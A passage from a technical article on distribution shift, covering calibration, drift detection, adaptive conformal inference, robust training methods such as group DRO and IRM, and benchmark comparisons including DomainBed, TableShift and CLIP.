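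The theorem does not apply directly to pictures, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on unfamiliar pictures. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle averaged 95% confidence on ordinary test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which all ten answers are wrong. The difference helps somewhat, but a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the ordinary pictures would also accept 78% of the house numbers.

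Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence on random noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, but on photographs of other kinds of object it stayed at 76%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the training data. This provably prevents high confidence on inputs extremely far from the training data, but many shifted inputs are closer than that.

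### Calibration under shift

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

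Teams often correct confidence by temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections last. They distorted pictures in 16 ways at five strengths, and replaced a growing share of the values in advertising data with random ones. The table shows the calibration error that each method exceeded on the worst quarter of the shifted datasets:

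| Data | Uncorrected network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 28.8 points | 18.0 points | 11.0 points |
| ImageNet (larger pictures) | 16.4 points | 12.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Clicks on advertisements | 13.5 points | 14.9 points | 14.1 points |

Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew stronger, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several networks helped most on the images, but on the advertising data both corrections produced a slightly larger error than no correction.

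Some newer networks have become better calibrated after a shift in their data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image networks with three newer ones that had more extensive pretraining. On a newly collected set of pictures similar to ImageNet's, calibration error rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points in the newer ones. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but the newer networks had been underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the change offset their existing error.

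Recalibration can then make calibration worse after a shift. Suppose a network is 85% accurate with an average confidence of 76%, and temperature scaling raises its confidence to 85%. If a shift lowers accuracy to 70% and reduces confidence by 5 points with or without scaling, the unscaled network is overconfident by 1 point and the scaled one by 10. Hekler and colleagues found this effect in a network called EVA, whose calibration error under the strongest distortions was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it. When they fine-tuned networks on pictures of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with the strength of the shift, in both new and old designs.

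The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can grow large when image quality drops. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen image encoders, each with a simple classifier on top, on four satellite image classification tasks with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. Without distortion, average accuracy was 84% and calibration error, which measures this gap, was about 4 points. Under moderately heavy cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and calibration error exceeded 20 points for all but one encoder. At the highest setting, cloud covered the whole image and accuracy was 15%. Perhaps no model could have classified these images much better, but a calibrated one would have had low confidence, and nearly all of those tested were overconfident.

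Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error on clear images and again on cloudy ones, and found almost no relation between the two rankings (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). Testing on clear images would therefore not have helped a team choose an encoder that was better calibrated on cloudy ones. Many wrong answers also came with high confidence, so models could not avoid those mistakes by declining to answer when confidence was low.

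Ensembles did not solve the problem in this study, probably because their members shared the same encoder and differed only in the small classifier. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that ensembles of separately trained networks were among the most effective remedies on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new hospital scanners. For single networks, adding a few unrelated texture images to the recalibration data also helped, but it often worsened calibration on ordinary data.

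All these tests changed the inputs. When only P(Y|X) changes, as with the gift-card purchases, the model's confidence doesn't change, because the model receives the same inputs as before.

### Monitoring the inputs

Teams can also watch for change from outside the model. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) writes that estimating a model's accuracy before outcomes are available is "extremely hard and often impossible", so teams have to look for other signs.

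An input monitor compares recent inputs with those from training, either one feature at a time or with a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. It works immediately, but it reacts to harmless changes. Suppose phones account for 50.0% of a million payments one month and 50.2% of a million the next. The difference is 2.8 times its standard error, so a standard test would detect a change, though one this small will rarely matter. A team that tests 20 unrelated features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Large changes can also be harmless, as they were for the benign Android apps.

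Mougan Navarro proposes monitoring feature attributions, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. Changes in a feature the model ignores don't affect these attributions. In his tests, monitoring attributions was a more sensitive way to detect changes in a model's behaviour than monitoring its inputs. But attributions depend only on the model and its inputs, so monitoring them misses pure concept shift, as other input monitoring does.

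### Monitoring the errors

An error monitor compares predictions with outcomes as labels arrive, so it can detect any kind of shift that makes the model less accurate on the labelled cases. The Page–Hinkley test, which goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, keeps a running total. Suppose a clinic's diagnostic model is normally wrong on 10% of patients, and the clinic wants to know if this rises to 15%. A simple version of the test works as follows:

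1. Start the total at 0.
2. Add 7 for each wrong diagnosis and subtract 1 for each right one, but never let the total fall below 0.
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 40.

If the first seven diagnoses are right, right, wrong, right, right, right and wrong, the total goes 0, 0, 7, 6, 5, 4, 11. The total would stay level on average at an error rate of 12.5%, halfway between 10% and 15%. At 10%, it tends to fall by 0.2 per patient, so it keeps returning to 0. At 15%, it tends to rise by 0.2 per patient and takes up to about 200 patients to reach 40. At 30%, it tends to rise by 1.4 per patient and takes about 30 patients. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

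The usual version replaces the known error rate with the average of all errors so far. This removes the need for a baseline, but a slow rise in errors also raises the average, which can delay the alarm.

ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent results and considers different ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

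ε = √( ½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) ),

it reports a change and drops the oldest results. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the false alarm rate. Suppose the window holds 400 results with 10% errors, and the error rate then jumps to 40%. With δ = 0.05, ε is 0.34 after 50 new results, more than the difference of 0.30, so nothing happens. After about 70 new results, ε drops below 0.30 and ADWIN discards the old ones.

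The formula is conservative because it allows for many comparisons and makes no assumption about the variance of the errors. With this formula, detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% would require about 5,500 results from each period. A version that takes the variance into account requires fewer.

### How long detection takes

Even a single well-timed test needs many labels. Let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ the higher rate that the clinic wants to detect. The number of labelled cases it needs is about

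n = ( 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The constant 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For 10% and 15%, the result is (0.494 + 0.301)² / 0.0025, or about 250. The delay then depends on how fast labels arrive:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Labelled cases needed | Time at 20 labels a week | Time at 700 labels a week |
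|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 950 | 48 weeks | 9.5 days |
| 15% | 250 | over 12 weeks | 2.5 days |
| 20% | 70 | 3.5 weeks | 17 hours |
| 30% | 20 | 1 week | 5 hours |

If the clinic sees 1,000 patients a week but learns the true diagnosis of only 20, a rise in the error rate to 15% causes about 600 extra errors before the test is likely to detect it. A fraud campaign that lasts six weeks would be over by then.

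These figures are optimistic because they assume that the clinic knows its normal error rate exactly and that all 250 cases come from after the change. If the clinic tests in batches of 250 and the change comes halfway through a batch, the chance of detecting it in that batch falls from 80% to about 38%. The full delay in getting labels must also be added to these times.

The labelled cases may also leave out the model's new mistakes. If a fraud team checks only the payments its model rates as riskiest, it won't see a new type of fraud that the model rates as low-risk until customers report it. Until then, losses can grow while the share of real frauds among the team's alerts stays the same.

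### Estimating accuracy without labels

Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs cannot, in general, get around these delays. In the gift-card example, the error rate rose by 3 points while the inputs stayed the same, so the inputs alone could not have revealed the rise. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) showed that without assumptions about the shift, finding a model's accuracy on new data is as hard as finding the best possible classifier for that data.

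An estimate becomes possible if we assume enough about what stays fixed. Under label shift, for example, the model's own alarms reveal the new frequency of each outcome. Suppose a model flags 90% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments, and that these rates still hold. If it now flags 2.78% of all payments, the fraud rate π satisfies 0.9π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.0278, so π is 2%. The error rate is then 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. If fraudsters have changed their methods, however, the 90% no longer holds and the answer is wrong. (Under pure covariate shift, a team can reweight its old labelled cases, with the loss of precision described earlier.)

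The simplest general method takes the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. This assumes that the model is calibrated on the new data, which the satellite models clearly were not. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence instead. It has two steps:

1. On labelled held-out data, find the confidence threshold that makes the share of cases above it equal to the model's accuracy.
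2. On new data, take the share of cases above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on held-out data, and 10% of the held-out cases have a confidence below 0.72. If 25% of new cases fall below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The cases below the threshold don't have to be the mistakes, since only the totals need to match. This estimate can therefore work for a model already overconfident in training, as long as the relation between low confidence and the number of errors stays the same.

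This assumption can fail when a shift produces many confident errors, because the method counts every prediction above its confidence threshold as correct. Garg and colleagues found that their method was more accurate than earlier ones across many image and text datasets, but a team can't check the assumption for its own shift without labels from the new period.

### Adaptive conformal inference

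A team may not need to know a model's accuracy if each prediction comes with a reliable margin of error. Conformal prediction calculates this margin from past errors. Suppose a shop forecasts its daily sales, and 90% of its forecasts on held-out days were within 50 units of the true figure. It can then report each new forecast as a range of plus or minus 50, which will contain the true figure about 90% of the time if new days resemble the held-out ones. After a shift, the range may be too narrow to contain the true figure that often.

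Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome. Let α be the share of misses that the shop will accept, here 0.1, and let α_t be the setting it uses on day t. The range is wide enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of past errors. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the true figure fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009 and so widens the next range, while a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one day in ten is a miss.

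Over T days, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The long-run share of misses stays close to α for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. If α_t falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next day can't be a miss and α_t rises. If α_t goes above 1, the range is empty, so the next day must be a miss and α_t falls. This keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Each miss lowers α_t by a fixed amount and each hit raises it by a fixed amount, so α_t would leave those limits if the long-run share of misses were far from α.

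The method responds to changes too small for a test to detect quickly. Suppose a shift raises the miss rate by half at every setting, from 10% to 15%. With γ = 0.01, the expected excess over 10% halves about every 46 days, whereas a test with the error rates used above would need about 250 days to detect the rise. But the range also changes in response to random variation.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average miss rate. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the bound after 1,000 days is 9.1 percentage points, which allows a miss rate anywhere from 0.9% to 19.1%. Most real sequences should come closer to 10%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the ranges unstable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take α_t from 0.1 to below 0, and the next range includes every possible value.

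The theorem also gives no guarantee for any particular day or kind of day. A shop's ranges could miss on every day of a two-week sale and make up for it by being too wide for the rest of the year. A method that gave an infinite range on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would be useless, but it would have exactly the right average. The update also depends on learning outcomes promptly. A shop knows its sales by the evening, but if the clinic learned its patients' true diagnoses two months late, its ranges would respond to errors from two months earlier.

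## Training models to withstand change

A team may not notice a failure for weeks, so it benefits from a model that loses less accuracy in the meantime. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does nothing to prepare a model for change. Several methods alter the loss, the data or the last stage of training to make a model rely less on shortcuts. Teams apply these methods before deployment, without knowing what the new environment will look like, so each method depends on assumptions about it.

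### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) assumes that the model will meet some distribution Q from a set 𝒬, but not which one. It chooses the parameters θ that make the largest expected loss over the set as small as possible:

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) ] ].

ERM is the special case in which the set contains only the training distribution.

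The example of colour and shape illustrates how much depends on the set. In training, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and shape 75%. Consider three possible sets:

- Colour's agreement can fall to 80%. The colour rule's worst-case accuracy is then 80%, which still beats shape, so the method chooses colour. The set is too small to help if colour later reverses and accuracy drops to 10%.
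- Colour's agreement can fall to 10%. The method now chooses shape, which is right 75% of the time whatever happens to colour.
- Shape can lose its relation to the label too. The set then includes a distribution in which both cues are useless, so no rule has a worst-case accuracy above 50%. The method has no reason to use either cue, even if neither will change.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that training a model to withstand too broad a set of distributions makes it overly pessimistic, because the set includes implausible ones.

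Robust training methods often guard against every distribution within some distance of the training data. This protects against small shifts of any kind, but Kim and colleagues point out that it is a poor fit for changes in the proportions of subgroups. When payments go from 90% laptops and 10% phones to the reverse, 80% of the probability moves. A set of distributions large enough to include that change also includes every other change of the same size. If a model is wrong on 5% of training cases, one such change would make those cases 85% of the total. The method would then concentrate on them, though many may be mislabelled or impossible to predict.

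Group DRO restricts the set of distributions to mixtures of groups that the team defines in advance. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The method therefore minimises the highest group loss. With one group for laptops and one for phones, the set covers every mix of the two but no distribution made up only of mislabelled payments. The team needs to know the group of each training case, but not of new cases.

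Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut because they are common in contradictions. Each group was one combination of label and shortcut. The smallest in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data:

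| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard training | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard training | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO made little difference on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training case, so the training loss was close to zero in every group with either method. When training stops early, the network can't fit every case, and ERM fits the rare groups poorly, which group DRO avoids. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image tasks.

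The fairest comparison is between the best version of each method. On that basis, group DRO's accuracy on the worst-performing group is higher than standard training's by 26 percentage points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, while its average accuracy is about 1 to 4 points lower. These gains are large, but the test measured accuracy on the same groups that the researchers had specified in training.

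Groups that describe the wrong difference give much less protection. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under some technical conditions, minimising the worst loss over several training environments is equivalent to ERM with different weights on the environments. In the coloured digits, colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Under any weighting of the two, colour is right at least 80% of the time, so it still predicts the label better than shape does. If a team instead groups the same pictures by label and colour, some mixture of the groups reproduces the reversal, so group DRO favours a model that uses shape.

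### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for teams that have data from several environments, such as different hospitals or months, but don't know which features are shortcuts. A network turns each input into a representation, and a classifier predicts the outcome from that representation. IRM trains the network to produce representations for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

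A digit's colour fails this test because it warrants 90% confidence in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single prediction is best in both. Its shape passes because it warrants 75% confidence in both.

Searching for such a representation directly is very hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

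Here f is the network's score, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies every score. If the slope is not zero, scaling every score up or down would reduce the loss in that environment, so the network is not optimal there.

For example, a rule that follows colour with 85% confidence is underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other. Its slopes are −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A rule that follows shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both environments, but its ordinary loss, summed over the two, is 0.28 higher. The shape rule therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 19. With a smaller λ, IRM can still select the colour rule.

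In Arjovsky and colleagues' test on the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was 66.9% accurate after the link between colour and label reversed, compared with 17.1% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. IRM was less accurate than ERM in the training environments, at 70.8% compared with 87.4%.

### How invariance can mislead

A relation between a feature and the label can hold in every training environment and still fail in the next one. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed how many environments IRM needs to rule this out. In their model, some features always have the same relation to the label, while d other features have averages that vary between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so sampling error does not affect the results.

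When the input is a linear mixture of lasting and changeable features, the best solution under invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses only the lasting features if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the best solution also uses changeable features, and it has a lower training error than the intended solution, which uses only the lasting ones.

An example with two changeable features and two months of payments shows why. Suppose that in March the features average 2 and 1 for frauds, and −2 and −1 for genuine payments. In April they average 1 and 2 for frauds, and −1 and −2 for genuine payments. Each feature's relation to fraud has changed, but their sum averages 3 for frauds and −3 for genuine payments in both months. If the spread of values also stays the same, a classifier based on the sum is optimal in both months, so IRM accepts it. If both features average −1 for frauds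 in May, their sum will average −2, and the classifier will tend to mistake frauds for genuine payments. Training data from a third month in which both features averaged 1 for frauds would have exposed the problem, because their sum would have averaged 2 instead of 3.

This condition is hard to meet when the world changes fast. With 100 changeable features, a team that treats each week as an environment needs 101 weeks of data, and the lasting relations must hold that whole time. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires more environments as the number of dimensions grows, but they found that two were often enough in practice. The coloured digits may have been an easy case, since colour was the only shortcut.

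For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that the penalty fails to exclude. It uses only lasting features near the training environments and behaves like a model trained by ERM everywhere else. Because almost no training cases fall outside those regions, its penalty is close to zero and shrinks exponentially as the number of changeable features grows. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it matches ERM on nearly every case, and if the shortcuts reverse strongly enough, it is wrong almost every time. Such predictors can be excluded only if the training environments nearly cover the possible ones, and ERM would probably do just as well with such data.

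The proof shows that this bad solution exists and has nearly the same value under IRM's objective as the good one, so a low penalty is weak evidence that a model is safe. But the proof doesn't show that gradient descent would reach the bad solution, or that IRM always fails, and training on the coloured digits reached a much better one.

### Retraining the last layer

A neural network for classification usually ends in a linear layer, which multiplies each feature computed by the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argues that networks trained by ERM often learn the lasting features as well as the shortcut, so it is enough to correct the final weights. The method has three steps:

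1. Train the whole network by ERM.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Fit a new last layer to a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

For Waterbirds, that dataset would contain equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. Kirichenko reports that this retraining matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard shortcut benchmarks. Retraining large image networks took only minutes on one graphics processor and made the networks rely less on backgrounds and textures.

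Retraining only the last layer can't recover a feature that the earlier layers have lost, and the experiments on simplicity bias and gradient starvation suggest that networks sometimes never learn it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observed that networks can also discard important features before the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

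Retraining the last layer also requires a balanced dataset, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains. To build one, a team has to know the shortcut and have enough examples that contradict it. A balanced set drawn from the Waterbirds training data could contain at most 224 pictures, 56 from each group. The last layer of ResNet-50, a common image network, weights 2,048 features, so with so few pictures it could easily fit chance correlations unless training penalizes large weights.

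### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples and keeps their labels. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes it as a way to remove features. For example, if every digit is recoloured at random, colour matches the label only half the time, so the network can't use colour to predict the label. It should then do about as well as the network trained on grey digits, which beat IRM. Unlike IRM, augmentation doesn't need training data from separate environments.

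But the team needs to know that colour is the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise distinguish augmentation, which enforces invariances that people already know, from IRM, which tries to discover unknown ones. Augmentation can also remove useful information if the team is wrong about what is irrelevant. Turning digits upside down makes a 6 look like a 9, and changing the colours in photographs of skin could hide a sign of disease.

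Altering training examples is easier with pictures than with payments because people know many changes that leave a picture's label the same. A company can shuffle device types among its training payments to stop a model from relying on them, but the model then loses any predictive value device type has now. The company also can't write a program to generate the fraud methods that criminals will use next month.

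### DomainBed

Many papers had reported that specialised training methods beat ERM, but they used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under equal conditions. It had seven image datasets, each divided into environments, which they called domains. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one.

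The researchers compared ERM with eight other methods, including group DRO, IRM and DANN. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method on each hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. All methods used the same augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, except on the two datasets of handwritten digits, where none was used.

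They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations. The first takes the one with the highest accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and takes the combination that does best on the domains left out. The third uses labelled cases from the hidden domain, which a real team would not have before deployment. These are the average accuracies over all seven datasets:

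| Cases used to choose settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases from training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Cases from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% (MMD) |

CORAL and MMD both train a network to produce features with similar distributions in every domain. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and note that other methods might also beat their own published results with the same techniques. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the study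 with turning the field's attention back to rigorous evaluation.

One large difference, on the coloured digits, is not visible in the averages. Over the three hidden domains, IRM scored a mean of 51.8% and ERM 52.0% under the first rule, but 70.2% and 58.5% under the third. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy in most of the domains, so a team that chooses λ by accuracy on its training domains will tend to choose a value that lets the model keep using colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. Even 50 labelled cases from the new environment would usually distinguish a model that is 17% accurate from one that is 67% accurate, but a team that has those cases could also use them to update its model.

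### TableShift and recent results

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* similarly compared 19 methods on its 15 tabular tasks, with 100 combinations of settings for each. The tasks include predicting students' answers at new schools and voting in a different region. No method was consistently better than boosted trees trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy on the training domains had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new ones, across tasks and models.

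Some robust methods did reduce the gap between the two accuracies, but mainly by lowering the first. If an ordinary model falls from 85% to 75% and a robust one from 80% to 75%, the robust model has half the gap but is no more accurate after the shift. Methods designed for label shift often lowered both figures. (Wang and colleagues also found no advantage for robust methods on tabular data.)

Two features of the test may have put the robust methods at a disadvantage. Most of these methods used simple neural networks rather than boosted trees, although a few exploratory combinations with better networks didn't change the overall result. The researchers also chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, the same rule that hid IRM's advantage on the coloured digits.

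Later comparisons still find only small differences on the standard image datasets. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM and IB-ERM, which penalises the amount of information a representation keeps. ERM was ahead on Office-Home (67.1% against 65.6%) and IB-ERM on Terra Incognita (50.3% against 49.0%). An earlier paper had reported 56.4% for IB-ERM on Terra Incognita, and an earlier benchmark 46.1% for ERM. Each method's score on that dataset therefore varied more between studies than the two methods differed in the rerun. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which covers phone sensor data, also describes the methods' success as highly sensitive to how researchers test them. It cites work in which better training practices substantially strengthened ERM.

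Methods that use extra information have done better. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave a classifier a short text description of each picture's style, such as "a pencil sketch". The classifier beat ordinary ERM on pooled data for most shifts in PACS, though only marginally with the largest pretrained models. Kim and colleagues' method, which uses unlabelled inputs from the new environment, also improved results substantially on Waterbirds, CelebA and the coloured digits.

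### Weak methods or unsuitable tests

The simplest explanation for this record is that the specialised methods don't work. They rarely beat ERM when both get the same network and the same amount of tuning, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' results give a theoretical reason to expect this from IRM. On this view, the earlier successes came from weak baselines and favourably chosen settings.

Another explanation is that the tests lack the shifts the methods were built for. In six of DomainBed's seven datasets, the domains differ in how the pictures look, but probably not in how a picture relates to its label. Only the dataset of coloured digits has a shortcut that reverses by design, and IRM performed best there when its settings suited the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves ask why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, when it would be easier to label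 a few cartoons. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that the standard domains are not well separated and may overlap with the pretraining data.

The second explanation fits the results better. Group DRO's 47-point lead on CelebA is too large to be due to tuning, and the rare groups in that test were known and the shortcut was strong. But this does not justify using the methods by default, because Group DRO needed labels for those groups, last-layer retraining needs a balanced dataset, and IRM needed labels from the hidden domain to choose its settings. A team without such information is in much the same position as the teams TableShift simulates, for which a well-tuned boosted tree was as good a choice as any.

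### Changes that the data and assumptions leave out

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give a simulated example with three predictors and these error rates:

| Predictor uses | First training domain | Second training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes of the outcome only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
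| One stable effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first predictor performs best in training but fails in the new domain. Keeping only the causes, a common recommendation, avoids this failure but loses a lot of accuracy. The third predictor is the best choice, but only because the process that produces the effect stays the same in the new domain, which the training data can't guarantee.

Jalaldoust and colleagues make such assumptions explicit. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark the processes that may differ in the new domain. Their method then estimates the highest error a predictor could have there, given the diagram and the training data, and can search for the predictor that makes this error lowest. The result depends on the diagram being accurate. If there is no limit on how the new domain can differ, no predictor has a guarantee.

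A fraud team could define groups by device, treat each month as an environment, and shuffle product names so that the model can't rely on them. But suppose every small gift-card purchase from a customer's usual device was genuine in the training data. If criminals then start making such purchases, none of these steps would have taught the model to flag them. IRM would treat the link between these purchases and genuine customers as stable, because it held in every month of training.

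## What large-scale pretraining changes

Pretraining changes the data a model learns from, whereas robust training methods change how it learns from that data. A developer trains the model on a large, broad dataset, such as pictures and text from the web, before it is fitted to a particular task. If the dataset is varied enough, it may already contain most of the conditions the model will encounter, so fewer changes will be new to the model.

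### Accuracy on the line

Some of the optimism about scale comes from a regularity in ordinary models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests and nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each on fresh data from its training distribution and on data from a different one. In most cases, the first score predicted the second very closely. R² in the table is the share of the variation in the second score that a straight line accounts for:

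| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | Pictures newly collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (larger pictures) | Pictures newly collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–13 | The worst region in 2016–18 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
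| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy to z = Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Suppose a shift lowers every model's z by 0.5. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy then scores 63% on the shifted data, one with 90% scores 78%, and one with 95% scores 87%. The better models lose less accuracy, with the 95% model dropping 8 points and the 80% model dropping 17.

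On this evidence, the simplest way to prepare for a shift is to improve in-distribution accuracy. But training for longer, changing a model's settings or adding more data of the same kind only moved models along the line, without making them more accurate after the shift than other models with the same in-distribution accuracy.

One exception was a test on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on these slides. In-distribution accuracy is therefore almost no help in choosing a model for a task like this.

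### Effective robustness and CLIP

Since a more accurate model usually does better after a shift anyway, researchers need a way to tell whether it has gained anything more. Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies before and after the shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same acc₁. If ordinary models with 75% accuracy fall to 63%, a model that falls from 75% to 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points. It may still be brittle, because effective robustness is measured against other models trained on old data, not against one trained on the new data.

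For years, no training method produced much effective robustness on several natural shifts in image data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first to show large gains. It learned to match 400 million pictures with the text that accompanied them on the web. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This method, called zero-shot classification, requires no training on the task itself. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose 12 points on the newly collected ImageNet pictures, whereas CLIP models lose 6.

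Fang and colleagues looked for the cause of CLIP's effective robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the role of language, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both sets had the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

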